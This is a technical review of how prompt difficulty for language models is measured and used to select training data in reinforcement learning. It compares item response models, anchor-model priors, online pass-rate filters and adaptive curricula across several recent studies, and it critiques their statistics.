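Two models with nearly the same overall score can succeed on different tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 software engineering tasks, with five runs per task and partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42 and differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks.

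Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. Judging by the variation that Vrdoljak and colleagues report, it would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96. But the benchmark may exaggerate the disagreement, because its designers selected tasks that were difficult for current models, and removing easy tasks tends to lower correlations. Each model also used its own developer's tool interface, so some of the differences may come from the tools.

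The models agreed about a few of the hardest tasks. All seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on one involving a compiler. But on a task about cancelling background jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. A single scale of ability can't explain that reversal. The grading rules contributed to it, because a run that broke certain conditions scored zero regardless of its other merits.

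Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, add such reversals to the Rasch model. They place every model $i$ and question $j$ at a point in a two-dimensional space and subtract the distance between them from the log-odds of success:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j - \lVert z_i - w_j\rVert.$$

Suppose two models both have an ability of 2 and attempt a question with difficulty 0. If one model is 0.5 away from the question and the other is 3 away, their success rates are 0.82 and 0.27, whereas the Rasch model would give both the same rate.

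The data cover 1,348 models and 5,761 questions in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of the small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions, compared with about 2,830 expected if their successes were unrelated. The two models therefore agreed only weakly on which questions were hard (a correlation of 0.24).

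Some of the disagreement comes from models favoring one answer. On a yes-or-no task, one model got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another model did the reverse. This habit should matter less for mathematics prompts that require a numerical answer, so the BBH results probably overstate how much models would disagree on a typical training set.

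Luo and colleagues also tested whether the distances added information to a comparison model that already accounted for how well each language model did on each combination of task and correct answer. On results left out of the fit, adding distances raised the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes from 70.2% to 71.7%. Some questions are therefore unusually hard for particular models, but the distances improved predictions only slightly in this test.

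### The same question in another language

Translating a question can also change its difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on a mathematics benchmark in eleven languages and a general knowledge benchmark in seven. They fitted item response models separately for each language and compared the results.

| Parameter | Average rank correlation between languages |
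|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | About 0.5 |
| Guessing rate | About 0.35 |
| Discrimination | About 0.10 |

Difficulty correlated most strongly between related languages. On the mathematics benchmark, the correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. Some of the 250 problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while the ranks of others varied widely. Estimation error is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences, because Dhar and colleagues split the models in half, fitted each half separately within a language, and found that the results agreed strongly.

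The two-parameter model needs discrimination to turn a difficulty into a success rate, so the result for discrimination is a problem for anyone who wants success rates as well as an ordering. A trainer who translates a dataset could reuse the old difficulties as a rough ordering, but should estimate discrimination again or use the Rasch model.

### Human difficulty

Textbook levels and exam results are also easy to obtain as difficulty labels, but they poorly predict which prompts are hard for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compares its Rasch difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures. Most correlations were weak, and they varied between datasets. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Many of these measures are only guesses at what people find hard, so they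 may also predict human difficulty poorly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from real students' test results. The rank correlation was 0.13 for medical licensing questions, about 0.30 for two reading tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

These low figures partly reflect how easy the tests were for models. More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest. The data can't show small differences in difficulty between questions that nearly every model solves. The reverse case was rare, since most models failed no more than 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest. The "machine consensus" that Li and colleagues describe refers to the models' estimates of what students would find difficult,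 not to which questions the models themselves got right.

Human and model difficulty overlap more on some tasks that remain hard for many models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three human attempts solved and 17.8% of those that all three failed. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human attempts failed, so human results would be a poor filter for a model that strong.

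Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question, can be used to predict how hard the question is for people or for the model itself. They trained linear predictors, called probes, on competition mathematics problems that had difficulty scores from students. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the student scores, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

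The two correlations are not quite comparable, because the student scores came from large numbers of test takers, while each GPT-OSS success rate came from only five responses. Measurement error would therefore lower the correlation for GPT-OSS even if the activations held equally good information about both. At high effort, the model also solves most problems, which leaves less variation to predict.

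Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model seem to diverge as the model reasons for longer. The correlation between student difficulty and the difficulty that the probes predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of effort, the probes also predicted the model's failures better than the student scores did. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human labels could become increasingly misleading for choosing training data. A probe is an alternative that needs no second model, but the trainer would first have to collect pass rates to train it and might have to retrain it as the policy changes.

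### Another model's results as a starting point

Training rules depend less on a prompt's exact rank than on whether the policy solves it never, sometimes or always. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which presents a method for generating training problems, tests how far two models agree on these categories. The researchers took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve in every attempt and had gpt-oss-120b generate eight responses to each, of up to 32,000 tokens per response. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different category.

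Some prompts would have changed category even if the same model had been measured twice. A policy with a success rate of 0.9 on a prompt gets all eight responses right 43% of the time, so two measurements would put that prompt in different categories about half the time. Measuring one model twice would have shown how much of the 32.3% was noise. Chakma and colleagues found that sorting prompts by 32 responses gave a different result from a measurement that used more responses for 6.7% of prompts, but eight responses would be less reliable than 32.

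A stand-in model's estimate of difficulty also goes out of date as the policy improves. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training batches were easier for an outside model than for the starting policy, but harder than they were for the trained policy.

*ThinkPrior* deals with both problems by using another model's results only as a first guess. Before training, a small "anchor" model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers every prompt 16 times. Its pass rate $\hat\varphi$ sets the starting values of a Beta distribution for the policy's success rate:

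$$\alpha = 4\hat\varphi + 0.001, \qquad \beta = 4(1-\hat\varphi) + 0.001.$$

The anchor's 16 responses count as about four from the policy because they come from a different model. The method calculates the chance that a group of eight responses will include both correct and incorrect ones, averaged over the distribution of possible success rates, and trains on the prompts with the highest chance. A prompt that the anchor solved eight times out of 16 scores 0.89, one that it solved four times scores 0.72, and one that it always solved scores about 0.001. Once the policy answers a prompt, its results update the distribution, and a single group of eight outweighs the anchor's responses.

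The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 MATH problems for 60 steps, with 16 runs per method. Starting from the anchor's results instead of a flat prior cut the share of unanimous groups in the first ten steps by 55%. Final accuracy on MATH500 was 0.7 points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 3.5, so the gain may not be real.

Combined with the dynamic sampling from *DAPO*, the method generated 7,381 responses per run instead of 8,256, a saving of 10.6%, with the same MATH500 accuracy. The anchor needed 4,000 responses to save these 875. If the compute per response is proportional to model size, the savings make up for the compute used by the anchor after about two runs on the same prompts.

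The paper also compares the anchor's pass rates with reference pass rates from 32 responses per prompt. The comparison includes a two-parameter item response model fitted to many models' answers.

| Source of difficulty | Rank correlation, all 250 prompts | Rank correlation, 76 most useful prompts | Unanimous groups, first ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 0.62 | 0.38 | 13.8% |
| Item response model | 0.76 | 0.45 | 12.5% |
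| Length of a small model's reasoning | 0.27 | 0.25 | 21.7% |

The useful prompts are those with more than an 80% chance of a mixed group, which means success rates between about 0.18 and 0.82. Agreement is much weaker among these prompts than across the whole set. Correlations usually fall when the range narrows, so this doesn't mean that models disagree more about medium prompts than about others. Halving the spread of difficulties would be enough to produce a drop from 0.62 to 0.38. But a trainer has to choose among the useful prompts, so a correlation over a whole dataset exaggerates how useful a stand-in will be. The item response model had a clear lead when measured across all 250 prompts, but it reduced the share of unanimous groups by only about one percentage point.

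The anchor's pass rates were also too high, averaging 0.25 while the reference rates averaged about 0.15. As a result, 13 of the 19 prompts it always solved were in the useful range, along with eight of the 99 it never solved. These 21 prompts, more than a quarter of the 76 useful ones, started near the bottom of the list. Most did not stay there, since training had reached 69 of the 76 by step 30. However, a prompt's estimate improves only after the policy tries it, and the method never reserves attempts for prompts with low scores.

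All the models in these experiments belong to the Qwen family, which may have increased their agreement. The word-puzzle results suggest that an anchor from another developer would agree less with the policy. Pass rates also depend on the settings used to measure them. In the *MagicBeanStalk* experiments, raising gpt-oss-120b's response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) recommends that developers publish difficulty labels with a date and the name of the model they describe.

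## Whether up-to-date difficulty trains better models

An accurate estimate of the current policy's success rates is only useful if it leads to a better model or a shorter run. Earlier results are mixed. Adding FADE's estimates to other selection methods raised their accuracy, and MoPPS did worse late in training when it relied on the starting model's pass rates. But A\*-PO used pass rates from a frozen model and roughly matched GRPO.

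Training runs are hard to compare fairly because two runs with the same number of updates can use very different amounts of compute. A method that discards prompts generates more responses per update. Suppose each prompt gets a group of 16 responses and success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every count of correct answers from 0 to 16 is equally likely. A filter that keeps pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 accepts seven of the 17 counts, so it needs about 2.4 groups for each one it keeps. A filter that keeps rates between 0.4 and 0.6 accepts three counts and needs about 5.7 groups.

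### Filtering with the current policy

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* compares filters based on the current policy with filters based on measurements made before training. Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on competition mathematics. The online filter draws 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and keeps sampling until it has 16 prompts with pass rates in a chosen range. Every run used the same number of prompts per update, but the filtered runs generated more responses. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

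| Prompts kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Best filter or schedule measured before training | 28.4% |
| Current pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| Current pass rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4% |
| Current pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Current pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Current pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |

In the paper's introduction, online filtering leads offline filtering by 4.2 points, but in the latest version's results, the best online filter leads the best offline method by only 1.7 points. When online filtering uses the same range as the offline methods, 0.2 to 0.8, it leads by 1.4 points.

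Among the offline methods, pass rates from an outside model worked better on average than pass rates from the starting checkpoint. The outside model's pass rates fell between those of the starting and trained policies, so they may have been closer to the policy's own midway through training. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against using the policy's own success rate.

Differences of one or two points could also be noise. Removing only the prompts that the model always solved lowered the average to 24.2%, although those prompts provide no training signal about correctness. They may have provided some signal about formatting and language, which the runs also rewarded. The headline gain of ten points on AIME is three problems out of thirty. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 39.6% with ordinary GRPO to 41.8% with the 0.3–0.7 range.

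Filtered runs passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score within 60% of its training time, even counting the time spent on extra responses. The narrowest range needed the fewest updates to do so, less than half as many as GRPO, but each batch took longer to fill.

### Why aim for one half

Bae and colleagues justify the target of 0.5 by measuring how far the optimal policy is from the starting policy. Their measure follows from the formula for $V^*$:

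$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

They argue that this is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, so medium prompts offer the most room for improvement.

The $p$ in this argument is the starting policy's success rate, while the filter uses the current policy's. The algorithm narrows this gap by resetting the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round, but the two diverge again during the round.

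The inequality is also false, since at $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ the divergence is 0.120, below the supposed lower bound of 0.125. The derivation drops higher-order terms, which is reasonable only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact divergence is 4.3 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and 6.7 for one with a rate of 0.1. For small $\beta$, the divergence peaks near $p = \beta$, because the optimal policy solves nearly every prompt and the success rate must rise most on hard ones. With a weak penalty, this measure therefore favours hard prompts.

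The earlier gradient formula, $\nabla p = p(1-p)(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, gives a better reason to choose prompts of medium difficulty, because it uses the current policy's success rate and doesn't depend on a penalty. However, it describes the size of the next update, and the prompts that produce the largest updates may not be the ones that improve the final model most.

### Cheaper ways to stay current

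*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCL, a method that avoids generating responses that will be discarded. PCL, which also appeared in the FADE comparison, trains a value model to predict the policy's success rate from the text of a prompt. In the main experiments, it draws 2,048 candidate prompts at each step and keeps the 512 whose predicted success rates are closest to 0.5. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of these, and the value model learns from the resulting pass rates, so its predictions are one update behind the policy.

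PCL found medium-difficulty prompts 12.1 times as fast as sampling responses did on MATH, and 16.9 times as fast on DeepScaleR, another mathematics dataset. According to a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes, PCL's predictions were about as accurate as pass rates from three responses. The results below also come from that summary, and the times are how long each run took to reach its best score.

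| Model and training data | Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepScaleR | PCL | 52.0% (benchmark average) | 41.8 hours |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepScaleR | Dynamic sampling | 51.5% (benchmark average) | 69.5 hours |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | PCL | 83.4% (MATH500) | 14.0 hours |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | GRPO | 83.0% (MATH500) | 29.2 hours |

PCL's estimates are rougher and slightly older than those from dynamic sampling, yet PCL reached about the same accuracy. A rough estimate of the current success rate therefore seems to be enough for selecting prompts, and the benefit is mainly shorter training. PCL did less well in the GPS and FADE experiments, which other groups ran.

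*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) selects prompts without extra responses or a value model. It puts prompts with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 into a buffer and reuses them after at least ten updates, starting with those closest to 0.5. The current policy then generates new responses to them. At most three quarters of each 32-prompt batch comes from the buffer, and each prompt can be reused up to 15 times.

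Prompt Replay was compared with ordinary training on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, with accuracy measured after equal training time. It generated fewer responses to prompts the model could not solve, and accuracy rose faster at first, but it then levelled off and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, the ordinary run continued for longer and levelled off about two points higher.

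Baroian and Berger think they reused prompts too much. When the buffer supplies three quarters of a batch, only eight prompts are new. One pass through their 13,000-prompt dataset would then take about 1,600 updates instead of 400. They ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

The speed advantage depended on response generation being the slowest part of training. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, responses were longer, so the researchers had to double the number of GPUs generating them. Some of these GPUs were then partly idle while the model updated, so generating fewer useless responses no longer saved time.

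In one test, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 prompts at every step worked as well as training it on all 13,000, or slightly better. Baroian and Berger link this to earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when their rewards are random. If they are right, accuracy gains on these models are weak evidence about which prompts a trainer should choose. ThinkPrior's accuracy results and some of FADE's came from Qwen2.5-Math models, though FADE also improved accuracy on Llama.

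### Schedules that respond to the model

A curriculum trains on easy prompts first and hard ones later. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) points out that a difficulty ranking made with the starting model becomes less accurate as that model changes. Its method therefore re-ranks only the next batch, using the current model.

It is unclear whether ordering prompts by difficulty matters much. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that ordering had no consistent advantage over uniform sampling in deductive reasoning, with either GRPO or supervised training. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that the best order differed across three tasks. Easy-to-hard order was best for Sudoku, at 20.5% compared with 16.4% for random order. Random order was best for code, at 60.7% compared with 58.0%, and a mixed schedule was best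 for synthetic mathematics problems. That paper based difficulty on properties such as the number of blank Sudoku cells, so it did not test a ranking that changes with the policy.

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, test whether a schedule should respond to the model's progress. Their task is Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. They sort problems into four groups, numbered $k = 0$ to $3$, by whether the problem has two, three, four or five numbers. After a fraction $u$ of training, the chance of sampling group $k$ is proportional to

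$$\exp\left(-\frac{(k-3u^{\gamma})^2}{2s^2}\right) + 0.01.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the pace of the move to harder problems, and $s$ sets how widely the sampler spreads across difficulty groups. The fixed schedule keeps both at 0.5. The closed-loop schedule tests the model every 100 updates on 100 held-out problems from each group. It moves to harder problems sooner if accuracy is above preset thresholds and later if accuracy is below them. It also widens the spread if accuracy on either of the two easiest groups has fallen from its best level.

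All runs trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,600 updates with the same number of training responses. The extra tests made training take longer. In one set of runs, it took 12.9 hours with the closed loop, 11.5 with the fixed schedule and 10.8 with ordinary GRPO. The table shows accuracy for each random seed.

| Seed | GRPO | Fixed schedule | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
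| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Average | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

The closed loop beat the fixed schedule on every seed, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the methods were equally good. More than half of its average lead comes from seed 43. The researchers had also used one of the seeds, 42, to tune the controller. Compared with ordinary GRPO, much of the benefit came from avoiding two collapsed runs. On the two seeds where GRPO trained normally, the fixed schedule scored an average of 1.9 points lower than GRPO.

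Adaptation helped most on three-number problems, where accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 40.8% for the fixed schedule. On five-number problems, accuracy was 11.5% with adaptation and 9.7% with the fixed schedule. With three seeds, the model got ahead of the fixed schedule, so the controller sped up. With seed 44, the model stayed weak on three-number problems, and the controller mainly widened the spread.

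The feedback was quite crude, consisting of four accuracy figures every 100 updates. As in item response theory, the order of difficulty stayed fixed and the trainer updated only its estimate of the model's ability. Feedback also has to affect the schedule. Hsu and He's student project at Stanford, *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RL-Based Arithmetic Reasoning*, got a small gain on Countdown by moving to harder problems once accuracy passed a threshold. But its thresholds were so low that the method in effect followed a fixed schedule.

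### Forgetting solved prompts

A sampler that concentrates on medium-difficulty prompts stops training on those the model has solved. An all-correct group produces no gradient from the reward, but continuing to sample solved prompts lets training respond if the model gets worse at them. If a prompt's success rate falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the chance that a group of eight responses contains both correct and incorrect ones rises from 8% to 83%, and training can start to reverse the decline. If the sampler rarely draws the prompt, its recorded success rate stays high and the decline goes undetected. A method designed to follow the current policy can therefore have its most outdated estimates for the prompts it considers solved.

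In *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, another Stanford student project, Li attributes the failure of an adaptive sampler to forgetting. Li trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 updates, with 128 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. The fixed schedule used three-number problems for the first half of training and then added four-number problems. The adaptive sampler gave each prompt it had already tried a weight of $0.05 + \hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is a running average of the prompt's pass rates.

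| Method | All problems | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 53.0% | 74.2% | 33.4% |
| Fixed schedule | 56.2% | 76.8% | 37.3% |
| Adaptive sampler | 39.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% |

Li suggests that the sampler neglected three-number problems once the model had solved them, but the results do not establish this. Accuracy was about 26% lower in relative terms on both three-number and four-number problems, so the loss was not limited to the easier ones. The adaptive run also finished above its starting checkpoint, which scored 30.6%, so the model may have learned less rather than forgotten what it had learned. Testing saved checkpoints from that run would show whether accuracy on three-number problems was higher earlier in training.

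The sampler may also have had little chance to neglect any prompts. It gave untried prompts a weight of 4, at least 13 times that of any tried prompt, and the run drew only 12,800 prompts. With a training set of 100,000 prompts, about 99% of draws would still have been new prompts at the end. Li acknowledges that early sampling was close to uniform. An unlucky run is another possible explanation, since the experiment used one seed and 50 test problems.

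The closed-loop experiments provide some further evidence about forgetting. When Pant and colleagues kept the spread fixed on seed 43, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2%. However, they chose that seed after seeing the results, and widening the spread did not necessarily bring back the easiest problems. Halfway through training at the default pace, widening $s$ from 0.5 to 0.63 raises the share of three-number problems from 7% to 13%, but two-number problems stay below 1%. It also raises the share of hard, five-number problems from 17% to 24%.

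### Freshness, wasted responses and the target

Saraiya tries to isolate the effect of fresh estimates in a third Stanford project, *Feature-Space Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning*. One version measured 128 random prompts before training and kept the resulting weights. The other repeated the measurement every ten updates and also learned from each training batch. Both favoured prompts with success rates near 0.5 and used the same training settings. The second version scored about 7.5 points higher with one attempt per problem.

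Both versions assigned a default success rate of 0.5 to every unmeasured prompt, which gave those prompts the highest possible weight. With only 128 measurements, the frozen version therefore sampled almost uniformly, so the comparison is closer to one between some feedback and almost none. Yet the frozen version scored about four points below a uniform control at 16 attempts per problem, so differences of that size can probably arise by chance.

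Even the updated version sampled prompts almost uniformly. Saraiya reports an effective sample fraction of 99.5%, where 100% means all prompts have the same weight. Under the usual definition of this measure, weights this close to uniform can raise the share of mixed groups in a batch by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Better prompt selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 7.5-point lead, unless small changes early in training had large effects later.

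Bae and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the three possible sources of improvement. Dropping unanimous groups added 1.0 point for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Narrowing the range of pass rates to 0.3–0.7, with equally fresh estimates, added another 2.8 and 1.9 points. For the smaller model, replacing older pass rates with current ones while keeping the same range added 1.4 points. The choice of target thus had the largest measured effect, though all three effects are small enough for noise to matter.

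A target success rate of 0.5 may not be the best choice either. Gao, Kim and colleagues found that prompts with success rates near 0.5 were the most sample-efficient. But *Actor-Curator* (2026), which trains a second model to choose the problems that should improve the policy most, reports higher peak validation scores than PCL within 100 updates when training Qwen2.5-3B. Both methods adapt to the current policy, so this result is about which prompts to select rather than how recent the difficulty estimates are.

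Extra responses can also bring no benefit. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) compares DAPO, which includes dynamic sampling, with ordinary GRPO on models that search for information to answer questions. The two scores are the paper's two accuracy measures, each averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Responses generated | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 204,800 | 41.7% | 32.0% |
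| GRPO, larger batch | 307,200 | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| DAPO | 309,248 | 40.4% | 29.4% |

DAPO did worse than GRPO when both used nearly the same number of responses. DAPO changes more than the choice of prompts, so the filter may not be the cause. The larger GRPO batch did not help either, which suggests that the number of useful responses per update did not limit learning on this task.

To test whether up-to-date pass rates help, a developer could train several models with the same target range and total number of responses, varying only the age of the pass rates used to select prompts. Each setting would need several seeds, because the differences in these experiments are often no larger than the variation between runs.
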